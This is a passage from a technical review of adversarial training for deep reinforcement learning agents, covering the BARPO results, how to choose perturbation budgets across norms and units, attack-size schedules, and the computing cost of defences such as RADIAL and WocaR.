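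In the toy problem, this attacker swaps the states whenever the agent treats them differently, even if the swap helps the agent, so its behaviour is predictable. An agent that almost always takes B can learn to take A when it sees state 1, because it is then really in state 2. This raises its value under the attack towards 0.22. It can then learn to take A when it sees state 2 as well, which gives the best policy. Both steps improve its value under the attack, so the trap disappears. The first step makes the policy worse without attack, though, so a poor clean return early in training would not be surprising.

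The robot version works like this:

1. The program runs the current policy without attack and estimates the advantage of each recorded action.
2. For each true observation, ten steps of gradient search with added noise look for the perturbed observation with the largest KL divergence.
3. The program computes the PPO objective at the perturbed observation, using the recorded action and advantage.
4. It adds this term, with weight κ, to the ordinary PPO loss on the true observations and updates the policy.

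The budget rises from zero to its full size over the first 75% of training. BARPO searches for the same perturbations as the smoothness penalty. The penalty trains the agent to act at x as it does at s, while BARPO trains it to make good actions more likely at x and bad ones less likely. BARPO is thus close to ordinary adversarial augmentation, with the action-difference attack choosing the perturbed copies.

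Li and colleagues justify the choice of KL divergence with a theorem, which shows that if an attacker lowers the agent's value by small gradient steps, the damage is at least proportional to the divergence the perturbation causes. The perturbation with the largest divergence does not necessarily do the most damage. In the earlier example with three sensor readings, a harmful change and a harmless one had the same divergence. But BARPO doesn't need the most harmful perturbation, since it uses a somewhat weaker attacker to keep training from getting stuck.

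The table gives clean return followed by the lowest return under the six attacks.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smoothness penalty | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| BARPO without the ordinary PPO loss | 3675 / 1037 | 4287 / 3473 | 3619 / 3337 | 3647 / 2659 |
| BARPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

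The middle row is the fairest comparison with worst-case optimisation, because neither method trains on the true observations directly. Changing only how the program chose the perturbations raised clean return by 75% on Hopper and more than doubled it on the other three robots, including Humanoid, where it rose from 551 to 6177. Attacked return also rose on all four. Training on perturbed observations therefore does not by itself ruin clean return.

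Without attack, full BARPO's return is close to that of ordinary PPO, and higher on Hopper and the walker. It is also about the same on average as the return with the smoothness penalty, though lower on the walker and Ant. BARPO's advantage over the penalty is under attack, where its return is more than twice as high on the walker and HalfCheetah.

κ controls the remaining trade-off between clean and attacked return. On HalfCheetah, raising κ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean return from 5133 to 3843 and raised attacked return from 749 to 3436. On Ant, clean return fell from 5596 to 5024 while attacked return rose from 439 to 2825. The best compromise on HalfCheetah was 0.3, which lowered clean return by 6% and more than quadrupled attacked return. Hopper showed no such trade-off, since both clean and attacked return were higher at 0.3 than at either extreme.

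The size of BARPO's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure comes from one agent, and the walker's return under attack had a standard deviation of 1192 across episodes. Andam and colleagues searched much more widely for attackers when they tested other defences, and a similar search might lower BARPO's figures. Li and colleagues report that BARPO is insensitive to the number and size of its search steps. But the "worst" return they give for Ant in that check is 4171, the same as its return under Robust Sarsa, so they appear to have left out the stronger learned adversaries.

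The robot experiments also do not show directly why worst-case optimisation did so badly. In that method, the attacker chooses a false observation for each recorded action after the agent has drawn it, and relies on the noisy advantage estimate. BARPO's perturbations depend on neither the recorded action nor the advantage, so its success could come from a steadier training signal as well as from fewer poor stopping points. The toy problem proves that the second effect exists, but does not show how much it contributes in a deep network.

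### Flat optima and generalisation

Li and colleagues also suggest, based on the curvature of the objective around a trained policy, that sufficient robustness may improve generalisation. At a flat optimum, small changes to the network's weights barely affect return, and supervised learning researchers often associate flatness with better performance on new data.

They derive an upper limit on curvature for policies at which training can settle. Let c be the limit for ordinary training, applied to the squared size of the curvature. For worst-case training, their inequality rearranges to

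limit = c · ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the budget and with how sharply the agent's value curves as the perturbation changes. At ρ = 0.5, the two limits are equal. A more robust agent with ρ = 0.1 has a limit of c/9, so its optimum must be flatter. With ρ = 0.9 the limit is 9c, and the optimum may be much sharper. Weak robustness could therefore harm generalisation, on this argument, while strong robustness could help it.

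The result for worst-case training relies on the unusual condition that the learning rate is at least 2 divided by the smallest curvature. At that rate, a plain gradient step overshoots the optimum in every direction and lands at least as far away on the other side. The limit for ordinary training needs no such condition. Both results give limits on curvature rather than measurements of it, and flatness is only associated with performance in new conditions. Li and colleagues tested their agents on the same robots used in training and did not measure clean return on unseen levels or with changed physics.

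## How large should the perturbation be relative to the input scale?

A perturbation budget can't be interpreted without its norm and units. Researchers mostly use budgets of 5% to 20% of each reading's standard deviation for simulated robots, and usually one brightness level for Atari games. These are benchmark settings, and a real sensor's error may be much larger or smaller. In the few experiments that vary the perturbation size, offline agents did best with the smallest perturbations tested, and online agents did better with varied sizes than with one fixed size.

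### One number, several units

Suppose that while a robot walks, the standard deviation is 0.2 radians for its joint angles and 5 radians per second for its joint velocities. An epsilon of 0.05 on the raw readings lets an attacker shift an angle by up to 25% of its standard deviation, but a velocity by only 1%. Programs often standardise readings first, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The same epsilon then allows a shift of up to 5% of the standard deviation in each, which is 0.01 radians (about half a degree) for the angle and 0.25 radians per second for the velocity.

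Standardising makes the readings comparable in spread but does not account for how accurate each sensor is. If the angle sensor can be wrong by 0.002 radians and the velocity estimate by 0.5 radians per second, and these errors are 1% and 10% of the respective standard deviations, a shared budget of 5% is five times too large for the angle and half as large as it should be for the velocity. Giving each reading i its own budget εᵢ solves this, and the one-step attack becomes dᵢ = εᵢ · sign(gᵢ).

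The standard deviations also depend on how the agent behaves. A walker that barely moves early in training might have a velocity standard deviation of 0.5 radians per second, which rises to 5 once it runs. If the program keeps updating its statistics, the perturbation allowed by a constant epsilon of 0.05 grows from 0.025 to 0.25 radians per second. This can also skew comparisons between finished agents, because a slow agent has smaller standard deviations than a fast one and so faces smaller physical errors at the same epsilon. Using the same fixed statistics for every agent avoids this.

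For images, the main risk is confusing the 0–1 and 0–255 pixel scales. One brightness level is 1/255 on the first scale and 1 on the second, so a program that adds 1/255 to pixels still on the 0–255 scale makes the perturbation 255 times too small.

### Converting between norms

For a perturbation d of n readings,

‖d‖∞ ≤ ‖d‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖d‖∞

A change of 0.15 in each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings has an L2 length of 0.15 × √17, or 0.62. A change of 1/255 in each of an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs has an L2 length of (1/255) × √28,224, or 0.66. These lengths are nearly equal, but the first change shifts every reading by a noticeable fraction of its normal variation, while the second is barely visible. L2 length is therefore a poor way to compare budgets across problems with different numbers of inputs.

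Perturbations of equal L2 length can also be very different attacks on the same input. On HalfCheetah, an L2 budget of 0.62 includes every perturbation allowed by the L-infinity budget of 0.15, but it also allows a shift of 0.62 in a single reading. An L2 budget of 0.15 rules out that shift, but an attacker who spreads the change evenly can then move each reading by only 0.036.

Two budgets can instead be matched by how much damage they allow. If the attacked objective is roughly linear with gradient g, an L2 attack of length r does as much damage as an L-infinity attack of size ε when

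r = ε · ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the earlier example with weights (2, −1, 0.5), an L-infinity budget of 0.05 has the same effect as an L2 budget of 0.076. The gradient differs between agents and between states, so no fixed conversion factor makes the two attacks equally strong everywhere.

### Budgets in use

The table lists budgets from several studies. The last column gives the L2 length of the largest allowed perturbation.

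| Problem | Source | Budget | Norm and units | L2 length |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Atari games | Huang and colleagues | 0.001 | L-infinity, brightness from 0 to 1 | 0.17 |
| Atari games | Zhang and colleagues | 1/255 | L-infinity, brightness from 0 to 1 | 0.66 |
| Walker2d | Zhang and colleagues | 0.05 | L-infinity, normalised readings | 0.21 |
| Hopper | Zhang and colleagues | 0.075 | L-infinity, normalised readings | 0.25 |
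| Humanoid | Zhang and colleagues | 0.075 | L-infinity, normalised readings | 1.45 |
| Ant | Zhang and colleagues | 0.2 | L-infinity, normalised readings | 2.11 |
| Inverted Pendulum | Zhang and colleagues | 0.3 | L-infinity, normalised readings | 0.60 |
| Reacher | Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 | L-infinity, normalised readings | 4.97 |
| HalfCheetah | Li and colleagues | 0.15 | probably as for Walker2d | 0.62 |
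| HalfCheetah | Schott and colleagues | 0.3 | L2, probably raw readings | 0.30 |
| Offline robot tasks | Sinha and colleagues | 0.0001 | multiplier of the gradient | no fixed limit |

Li and colleagues also use 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues used the same values five years earlier, which suggests that Li and colleagues' other budgets are in the same units. For Ant, Li and colleagues use 0.15, not 0.2. Schott and colleagues don't mention normalisation in their published settings, so their 0.3 probably refers to raw readings. If so, the attacker could change one joint angle by 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees.

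Zhang and colleagues motivate the problem with sensor error, such as a GPS reading that places a car on the wrong side of a wall, and suggest choosing the allowed perturbations separately for each task. But all the robots in the table are simulated, and the simulator gives exact readings, so their budgets do not describe the error of a particular physical sensor. The Atari budget of 1/255 has a clearer meaning because it equals one brightness level.

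The budget an agent can withstand depends heavily on the task. On Inverted Pendulum, where a cart balances a pole, the budget was 0.3. An agent trained with DDPG (an actor-critic algorithm) scored 1000 without attack and 92 under the strongest of five attacks. With the smoothness penalty it still scored 1000 under attack, so the perturbed observations evidently contained enough information to balance the pole under these attacks. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the budget was 1.5 standard deviations. The penalty raised the score under attack from −27.87 to −12.10, still far below the −5.38 the same agent scored without attack. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because so large a budget can make the target appear somewhere else.

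The tolerable size also depends on how training uses the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO walkers with the critic attack, at a budget of 0.05, in half or all of the training steps. These agents returned −11 and −113 without attack, compared with 4619.5 for ordinary PPO. Training with the smoothness penalty and gradient search at the same budget gave a return of 4911.8 without attack, so a walker could learn at that budget.

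### How small should an offline perturbation be?

Sinha and colleagues tested perturbation size most directly, using S4RL, the offline method that averages the critic over perturbed copies of each observation. They varied the adversarial step and the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on five robot-arm tasks. The table gives percentage success rates for two of the tasks and the average over all five.

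| Augmentation | Size | Reach | Sweep into a hole | Average of five tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 77 | 32 | 39.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | 50 | 36 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 88 | 65 | 58.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.0001 | 93 | 79 | 66.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 53 | 47 | 32.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.001 | 80 | 64 | 51.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0001 | 85 | 61 | 54.2 |

At 0.01, adversarial and noise augmentation both did worse on average than no augmentation, and the adversarial direction had no advantage over noise. Success on the reaching task fell by 27 points, while sweeping still improved slightly.

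Sinha and colleagues attribute the losses to altered observations whose meaning has changed. The recorded reward may then no longer match the observation. In manipulation, a small change in distance can be enough to cause this. If the gripper's position is given in metres, an error of 0.01 is a centimetre, which can be the difference between touching an object and missing it.

The smallest adversarial step tested, 0.0001, was the best on all five tasks, so the experiment doesn't show where the optimum lies. As the step shrinks to zero, the copies become identical to the original and the benefit must disappear, so success has to start falling below 0.0001. With noise, success averaged 56.4% at 0.0003, the scale used in the main experiments. This was slightly higher than at 0.001 or 0.0001, but the study doesn't report the spread between runs.

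The value 0.0001 also can't be copied to another problem, because S4RL's steps grow with the scale of the rewards. Dividing the gradient by its length would make the step size constant. PAADA, the method for unseen game levels, has a similar problem because it penalises distance instead of setting a hard limit.

### Raising the size during training

An agent that has not yet learned to walk gains little from attacks that make it fall immediately. Many methods therefore start with small perturbations and raise the budget as training proceeds. With full strength after three quarters of training, as in BARPO, a steady increase would be

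ε(t) = ε_max · min(1, t / 0.75T)

where t is the current training step and T the total. Over two million steps with a final budget of 0.05, the budget would be 0.01 after 300,000 steps and would reach 0.05 after 1.5 million.

Andam and colleagues found that agents trained against a learned adversary needed such a gradual increase to learn reliably. Evidence from a related problem is less favourable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in which an adversary disturbs a simulated robot physically, mostly by pushing it. One of these, CAT, increases the adversary's strength between 20% and 80% of training. Against newly trained adversaries, its agents scored lower on all four tasks than those trained with RARL, an older method without such a schedule (192.5 against 268.1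 on Cheetah-Run, for example). The two methods also use different kinds of adversary, so the schedule may not be the cause.

To set a fixed schedule, the designer has to predict how quickly the agent will learn. Schott and colleagues describe an alternative, A2P-SAC, which strengthens the attack when the agent performs well and weakens it when training becomes unstable. It perturbs actions rather than observations, but the same rule could set the budget for observation perturbations. Neither approach determines how large the perturbations should eventually be. Both also use the same strength in every state at any given point in training, although some states are far more dangerous than others.

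### Constant and random sizes

Most tests of adversarial training use one perturbation size. Schott and colleagues tested whether the resulting robustness carries over to other sizes. They trained a HalfCheetah agent normally for 20 million steps, then for another 30 million under a one-step critic attack of constant L2 length. Agents trained at a constant length did well at that length, but their robustness did not carry over well to much weaker or stronger attacks. Agents trained with lengths drawn uniformly at random between zero and a maximum were robust over a wider range.

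A constant attack might produce such specialised agents because an agent can learn to cancel it. Suppose an attacker always makes a walker's lean appear 0.05 smaller than it is. An agent trained only under this attack can learn to add 0.05 to every reading. It then overestimates its lean by 0.05 when there is no attack, and underestimates it by 0.05 under an attack of 0.1. If the shift varies between 0 and 0.1, no single correction removes it, so the agent has to learn behaviour that tolerates errors of different sizes. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and unlike the attack in this example, a real attack also changes direction as the agent learns.

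### A size for each state

Schott and colleagues' own method, published in January 2026, adjusts the size of the perturbation to the situation. They give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from a badly wrong observation, but on the bridge the same error makes it fall. Training should teach the agent to avoid the bridge if there is another route, but if there isn't, an attack that makes every crossing fail leaves the agent nothing to learn.

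Their reward-preserving attacks limit how much of the achievable return an attack may remove. For a state s and action a, an attack is allowed if the best policy for coping with it can still reach

Q_worst + α · (Q_clean − Q_worst)

where Q_clean is the best value without attack, Q_worst is the best value under the strongest attack, and α lies between 0 and 1. If the clean value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn 68. At α = 1 the attack may cost nothing, and at α = 0 the strongest attack is allowed.

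α also determines how much safety is worth. Suppose the bridge route is worth 100 without attack and 20 under the strongest attack, and a longer route is worth 90 and 80. If the attacker uses up the whole allowance, the two routes are worth 68 and 86 at α = 0.6, so the agent should take the longer one. At α = 0.9 they are worth 92 and 89, and the bridge is better. This only works with a sensible maximum budget. If the strongest attack could reduce the value of every route to the same minimum, the longer route would lose its advantage, and the agent would choose as if nobody were attacking.

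Nobody can compute the best policy against every possible attack on a real control problem. In the practical version, a slowly updated copy of the agent takes its place, and the program chooses each perturbation as follows:

1. The critic attack supplies the direction.
2. An extra critic predicts the return if the current perturbation has length η and later ones follow the α rule.
3. The program tests 40 lengths, starting at the maximum of 0.3 and making each 25% shorter than the one before. It selects the longest whose predicted return meets the limit.
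4. It draws the actual length from an exponential distribution that exceeds the selected length 1% of the time, and caps it at 0.5.

The original definition limits perturbations so that an ideal agent could still solve the task. The practical version uses a copy of the agent, so the limit instead preserves a share of what the current agent can earn. Perturbations therefore grow as the agent becomes more robust, much as they do under an adaptive schedule. Errors in the extra critic can make the attack vanish or stay at its maximum, so Schott and colleagues keep training that critic alongside the agent.

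The experiments covered only HalfCheetah, with three runs per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave strong returns across the tested range of perturbations, and 0.6 was best. In the critic-attack tests, these agents had higher returns than those trained with uniformly random perturbation lengths, whether or not their observations were perturbed. Two other attacks, one in random directions and one aimed at random nearby actions, gave similar results. In a few tests, agents trained for a particular perturbation size did slightly better at that size but worse without attack or under stronger attacks.

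The advantage may not come entirely from adapting to each state. An exponential distribution with these settings has a mean of 22% of the selected length, so when the method selects 0.3, the average perturbation is about 0.065, whereas uniform random lengths up to 0.3 average 0.15. The agents therefore trained mostly on small perturbations with occasional large ones, which might help by itself. Drawing lengths from the same exponential distribution in every state would separate the two effects, but the comparison includes only constant and uniform lengths.

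HalfCheetah is also a mild test, because its episodes do not end when the robot falls. Protecting the agent in critical states should matter more on Hopper or the walker, where one fall loses all later reward. The designer also still has to choose a budget, by setting the maximum length and the cap, and has to set α. Schott and colleagues chose all three by grid search.

### Weaker attacks when the agent is in danger

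RACER, the method of Wu and colleagues, adjusts the strength through the adversary's reward. An ordinary adversary earns the negative of the agent's reward r. RACER's adversary earns

−(r + R(s))

where R(s) measures how close the robot is to failure. For the walker, R rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, when it tilts or when the robot moves too fast. Suppose the walker earns 0.6 per step while running and nothing after a fall, and a fall leaves its torso at a height of 0.4. With a weight of 1 on height alone, R is 0 while the walker runs and 0.8 after the fall. The adversary earns −0.6 in the first case and −0.8 in the second, so it no longer gains by knocking the walker over.

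In five runs on a walking task, weakening the adversary in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk, while strengthening it in those states made training unstable. Against newly trained adversaries, the full RACER method scored 299.9 and QARL, which it extends, scored 253.5, both with a standard deviation of about 47. RACER also changes how the critics learn, so risk-dependent strength may explain only part of the difference. These adversaries push the robot and do not alter its observations, so the result is only indirect evidence about observation perturbations.

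A real attacker would not use smaller perturbations in dangerous states, so an agent trained with smaller ones there could be weakest where an attacker would strike. Kos and Song's attack on Pong did the most damage when it concentrated on critical moments. Schott and colleagues' agents performed well even though the test attacks kept the same size in every state, but that was on HalfCheetah, which has few states from which an agent cannot recover.

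### Choosing epsilon in practice

The perturbation size used in testing should match the errors or attacks the agent may face, while the size used in training can be whatever gives the best results in those tests. The following procedure sets the two sizes separately. Some of its steps are supported by experiments, and others only by reasoning.

1. Estimate the largest false value each sensor could plausibly deliver, in physical units, and divide it by that sensor's standard deviation from a fixed set of clean episodes. This gives a separate test budget for each reading. The benchmark studies in the table of budgets use one number for all readings, so this step is untested there.

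2. Look for true states less than two budgets apart that need different actions. As the two-state example shows, no training can fully protect an agent without memory if the attacker can make such states look the same. Where a mistake would be costly, a second sensor or a memory of past readings will help more than further training. This step rests on a proof about a toy problem.

3. For offline augmentation, try training sizes a factor of ten apart, and include zero and random noise of the same length. Sinha and colleagues' results support starting small, but their best adversarial size was the smallest they tried. The search should continue downwards until the clean return stops improving.

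4. For online training, raise the budget gradually. Andam and colleagues' experiments support this for training against a learned adversary, though the best length of the increase may differ between tasks.

5. Vary the size from step to step instead of always using the maximum. Schott and colleagues' experiment supports this on one robot. Uniform random lengths are the simplest option and need no extra critic.

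6. Test the finished agent without perturbation, at the test budget and at twice that budget, using several kinds of attack. The third test matters because protection can collapse when the budget doubles, as it did for the walker that Andam and colleagues trained with adversarial importance sampling. If the designer uses some of these attacks to choose the training size, the final figures should come from others, because the chosen agent will look better than it is against the attacks that selected it.

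## How much computation does it add?

Each step of a gradient attack adds a gradient calculation, and some methods take dozens of steps for every observation. In timings published in September 2026, training on the simulated robot HalfCheetah took 1.4 to 3.9 times as long with defences as with ordinary PPO when the defences used similar batch sizes. Random noise, one-step attacks and bounds on the network's outputs need less computation than a long gradient search, but each estimates the worst case less accurately.

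### Counting the passes

An ordinary update takes a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs for a batch of observations, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each attack step adds a similar pair of passes. An update with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one, or about 11 times as much for a 10-step attack.

The exact factor varies. An attack step can skip the gradients for the weights, which saves roughly a third of the work. A method that trains on both the true and the perturbed observation needs an extra pair of forward and backward passes. BARPO, for example, searches for ten steps and then trains on both, which makes 12 pairs. Li and colleagues avoid further computation by treating the finished perturbation as fixed, which leaves out the second-order terms for how the perturbation would change with the weights.

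An online agent's training time is split between simulation and updates. A 10-step attack on stored observations makes updates take 11 times as long but leaves the simulation time unchanged. If updates take 20% of the training time, training with the attack takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 times as long. With a slow simulator, where updates take only 2% of the time, it takes 1.2 times as long. An offline agent has no simulator, so its training takes 11 times as long.

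Simple robot simulators run so fast that updates can take most of the training time even with a tiny network. Andam and colleagues timed ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah with a network of two 64-unit layers, and updates took 78% of the time. With that split, a 10-step attack could make training almost nine times as long.

### Two augmentation methods

S4RL, the offline method of Sinha and colleagues, perturbs observations with single gradient steps. An ordinary critic update takes three passes: one forward pass at the observation, one at the next observation and one backward pass. Averaging over two noisy copies of each observation doubles this to six. The adversarial version also computes a gradient at each of the two observations, which takes a forward and a backward pass. This adds four passes if the two copies of an observation share a gradient, or eight if each copy has its own, for a total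 of 10 or 14.

The adversarial version needs about twice as many critic passes as the noise version. The difference in total time should be smaller, because CQL also evaluates sampled actions and S4RL trains the policy on unaltered observations. The adversarial version performed only slightly better than noise on locomotion tasks, but considerably better on robot-arm tasks.

PAADA, Zhang and Guo's method for unseen game levels, adds far more computation. It takes up to 50 gradient steps per transition, and each trajectory has 256 transitions, so a trajectory needs up to 12,800 gradients. With one trajectory from each of 500 training levels, an epoch needs up to 6.4 million gradients, and the 3004 epochs that use augmentation need up to about 19 billion in total. These are upper limits because the search stops early once the gradient is small enough.

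If PPO makes three passes over its data, it needs 384,000 ordinary gradients per epoch, so PAADA could raise the count almost 18-fold. About half of the extra work is avoidable, because the published algorithm perturbs every transition and then uses only some of the results. It could instead choose the transitions first and perturb only those. Mixreg, whose mean score was never below PAADA's, needs no attack gradients.

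### Attacks during episodes

The program can attack many stored observations at once. One call to the network can compute gradients for a batch of 64, and with a small network this takes little longer than computing one. During an episode, the agent can't act until it has received the perturbed observation, and the next observation doesn't exist until it has acted. A one-step attack therefore needs two million calls for two million steps in a single simulator, but 31,250 for one pass over the same observations in batches of 64. PPO usually makes several passes, and the attack has to be recomputed each time because the policy has changed, but ten passes still need only 312,500 calls. Running several simulators in parallel reduces the difference.

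A learned adversary also needs its own experience. The alternating training that Andam and colleagues implemented counts the agent's and the adversary's steps separately, so an agent that trains for 2 million steps can require another 2 million for its adversary. On a real robot running at 50 steps per second, the adversary's steps would take about 11 hours, during which its perturbations would be aimed at making the robot fail.

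The table gives HalfCheetah training times as multiples of PPO's total. All runs used Intel Xeon Platinum processors. WocaR estimates the worst-case value without running an attack.

| Training method | Collecting experience | Updates | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial importance sampling | 0.35 | 1.06 | 1.42 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.32 | 1.53 | 1.86 |
| RADIAL | 0.32 | 1.69 | 2.03 |
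| WocaR | 0.32 | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| Alternating, direct adversary | 0.65 | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Alternating, PA-AD | 2.40 | 1.47 | 3.87 |

Collecting experience took twice as long with alternating training against the direct adversary as with the smoothness penalty, as expected if alternating training needs twice as many steps. With PA-AD the time rose further, from 0.65 to 2.40, an increase longer than an entire PPO run. The gradient that PA-AD also computes before every action probably explains most of this increase.

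The comparison with PPO probably overstates how much computation the defences add. The smoothness penalty, RADIAL and WocaR collect experience in the same way as PPO, yet they took about 50% longer to collect it, so the settings or the code must have differed. Adversarial importance sampling took only 0.74 times as long as PPO when it used five parallel simulators and larger batches, but larger batches would presumably speed up PPO as well.

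### One gradient step instead of ten

Using one attack step instead of ten reduces the computation per update from about 11 times the ordinary amount to about twice. In the example where updates take 20% of the time, training then takes 1.2 times as long as usual instead of 3 times. The one-step attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, then takes a large step in the direction of the gradient's sign.

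Research on image classifiers has shown that training with a one-step attack can fail suddenly. The network still withstands that attack, but its accuracy under a multi-step attack drops almost to zero. This failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, happens because the network can learn a loss that curves so sharply that a single step misses its peak. Suppose the loss rises from 0 to 1 halfway to the edge of the budget and falls back to 0 at the edge. One full step lands on the edge, where the loss is 0, while several shorter steps can find the peak. Random starts make the attack less likely to miss such peaks, but do not always prevent this failure. A designer can detect the collapse by running a multi-step attack at intervals during training.

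Early experiments on Atari agents would probably have missed such a collapse, because they used the same kind of one-step attack for training and testing. Andam and colleagues found that one step of power iteration gave a better estimate than ten steps of SGLD, so the smoothness penalty might work without most of its gradient calculations. But they compared the two methods on an agent that was training with bounds on its outputs, and an agent trained against power iteration alone might still learn to make its estimates inaccurate.

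### Bounds on the network's outputs

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes RADIAL, which replaces the search with interval bounds. Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs. If every input has a known range, the largest possible sum uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights, and the smallest sum does the reverse. RADIAL calculates these ranges layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The resulting bounds hold for every perturbation in the budget.

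These bounds can be very loose, because the calculation treats the units in a layer as independent. Suppose two units both copy a reading that lies between 0.95 and 1.05, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Tighter methods track how the units depend on each other, but take longer.

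For a DQN, RADIAL penalises overlap between the possible Q-values of the recorded action a and those of each worse action y:

loss = D · max(0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + D/2), where D = Q(a) − Q(y)

Suppose Q(a) is 10, Q(y) is 6, and the bounds allow each to move by 3. Q(y) could then be as high as 9 and Q(a) as low as 7, so the loss is 4 × (9 − 7 + 2) = 16. If Q(y) were 9.9, the loss would be only about 0.6, because confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm. For PPO, RADIAL instead applies the usual loss to worst-case action probabilities.

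Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL trained about six times faster on Atari games than SA-DQN, which uses a tighter relaxation. Including the ordinary training that came first, RADIAL took 17 hours and SA-DQN took 35, so RADIAL reduced the total time by about half. These figures are consistent with roughly 13 hours of ordinary training for each agent, followed by 4 hours for RADIAL and 22 for SA-DQN.

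RADIAL barely reduced clean return on the four Atari games, and on BankHeist it did slightly better than ordinary DQN (1349.5 against 1325.5). On three Procgen games, it lowered scores on the training levels by 7% to 24%. On new levels, scores were almost unchanged in FruitBot and CoinRun and fell from 4.22 to 3.85 in Jumper. Lee and Hwang's results were worse, with large losses on StarPilot and Climber.

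RADIAL's results on robots differ between studies. Oikarinen and colleagues' RADIAL walker scored 5251.6 without attack after about 4 million steps, compared with 3635.3 for PPO. In Andam and colleagues' tests, a RADIAL walker trained for 2 million steps scored 3114, about half the score of one trained with the smoothness penalty. Li and colleagues measured a clean return of 2531 for RADIAL and 4662 for PPO. RADIAL may need more steps to learn to walk, which would offset some of the time it saves on each update, but the studies also used different budgets and code.

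Loose bounds may also make training less stable. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* reports that RADIAL's training was unstable on BankHeist and Freeway, and suggests that RADIAL's loose bounds may be one cause. Its larger batches are another possible cause, and the experiments do not separate the two.

### A worst-case value without an attacker

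RADIAL considers one decision at a time, and so misses damage that builds up over an episode. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, developed WocaR to estimate this damage without training an adversary. WocaR first uses bounds on the policy's outputs to find the set A(s′) of actions that an attacker could induce in the next state s′. It then trains a second critic, Q_w, towards the target

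r + γ · min Q_w(s′, a′), over all a′ in A(s′)

Suppose the reward is 1, the worst action in the set has a value of 50, and the action the agent would normally take has a value of 60. With γ = 0.99, the target is 50.5 instead of 60.4. The value of 50 already accounts for attacks on later steps, so the estimate covers the rest of the episode. The method also trains the policy to choose actions with a high worst-case value, and adds a smoothness penalty that has more weight in states where a wrong action would lose more reward.

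WocaR learns from experience the agent has already collected, so it needs no extra simulator steps. For continuous actions, it finds the minimum with 50 gradient steps. The computation this adds is limited because the steps change an action of a few numbers instead of a whole observation, and the program can run them in batches. In Andam and colleagues' code, the search also runs only once for each batch of new experience, before PPO's repeated updates.

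Liang and colleagues report that WocaR halved training time on Hopper, the walker and HalfCheetah compared with alternating training against PA-AD, and cut it by 32% on Ant. The later timings on HalfCheetah roughly agree, showing a 46% reduction. In those timings, however, WocaR was hardly faster than alternating training with the direct adversary.

On Atari, Liang and colleagues report total training times of 18 hours for WocaR, 17 for RADIAL and 35 for SA-DQN, each for 6 million frames on the same hardware. In BankHeist, with a budget of 3/255, WocaR scored 754 under the PA-AD attack, compared with 508 for RADIAL and 489 for SA-DQN. Its clean score was 1220, slightly below the 1308 of an ordinary DQN. On this game, WocaR was clearly more robust than RADIAL and took one more hour to train.

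The robot results are less convincing. Andam and colleagues attacked six defences, and WocaR had the lowest return under the strongest attack on all three robots: −88.8 on HalfCheetah, 595.9 on Hopper and 184.9 on the walker. It also had the highest clean return on HalfCheetah and the walker. Andam and colleagues may have tested WocaR without its smoothness penalty, since they left that penalty out of the other methods to isolate each one's contribution. In Li and colleagues' tests under the strongest attack, WocaR had a higher return than the smoothness penalty on HalfCheetah (2270 against 1443) and a lower one on Ant (1830 against 2355).

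According to Andam and colleagues, the original WocaR code departs from the published method by leaving out the state weights and computing the set of possible actions with a fixed perturbation of 0.01 on every robot. The usual test budgets run from 0.05 to 0.15, so the estimated worst case covered only an attacker 5 to 15 times weaker than those in the tests.

### Equal steps and unequal time

None of these comparisons gives every method the same total computing time. Andam and colleagues gave each agent the same network and 2 million training steps, but alternating training with PA-AD took about twice as long as training with the smoothness penalty. In that time, a designer could train two agents with the penalty and keep the better one, which could matter a good deal because results vary widely between training runs.

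The same problem affects methods meant to help agents in new conditions. The computing time PAADA uses for extra gradients might have been enough to run PPO or mixreg for much longer, or to train a larger network. Zhang and Guo matched the number of training epochs, so their results cannot show which use of the computing time would have helped most.

### The cost of testing

Thorough testing can take far more computation than training. Andam and colleagues trained 2328 attackers for each agent, most of them for 2 million steps. Together they used about 4.2 billion simulator steps, roughly 2000 times as many as the agent's own training. Testing the six defences took about 8292 CPU-hours per robot, or almost a year on one processor.

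A smaller search may be enough for a first test. Andam and colleagues sampled up to 56 Robust Sarsa settings at random instead of trying all 144 in their grid. As the sample grew, the attacks came closer to the strongest attack but never beat it. A designer could use a small random search to discard weak agents and save the full search for the final candidates.

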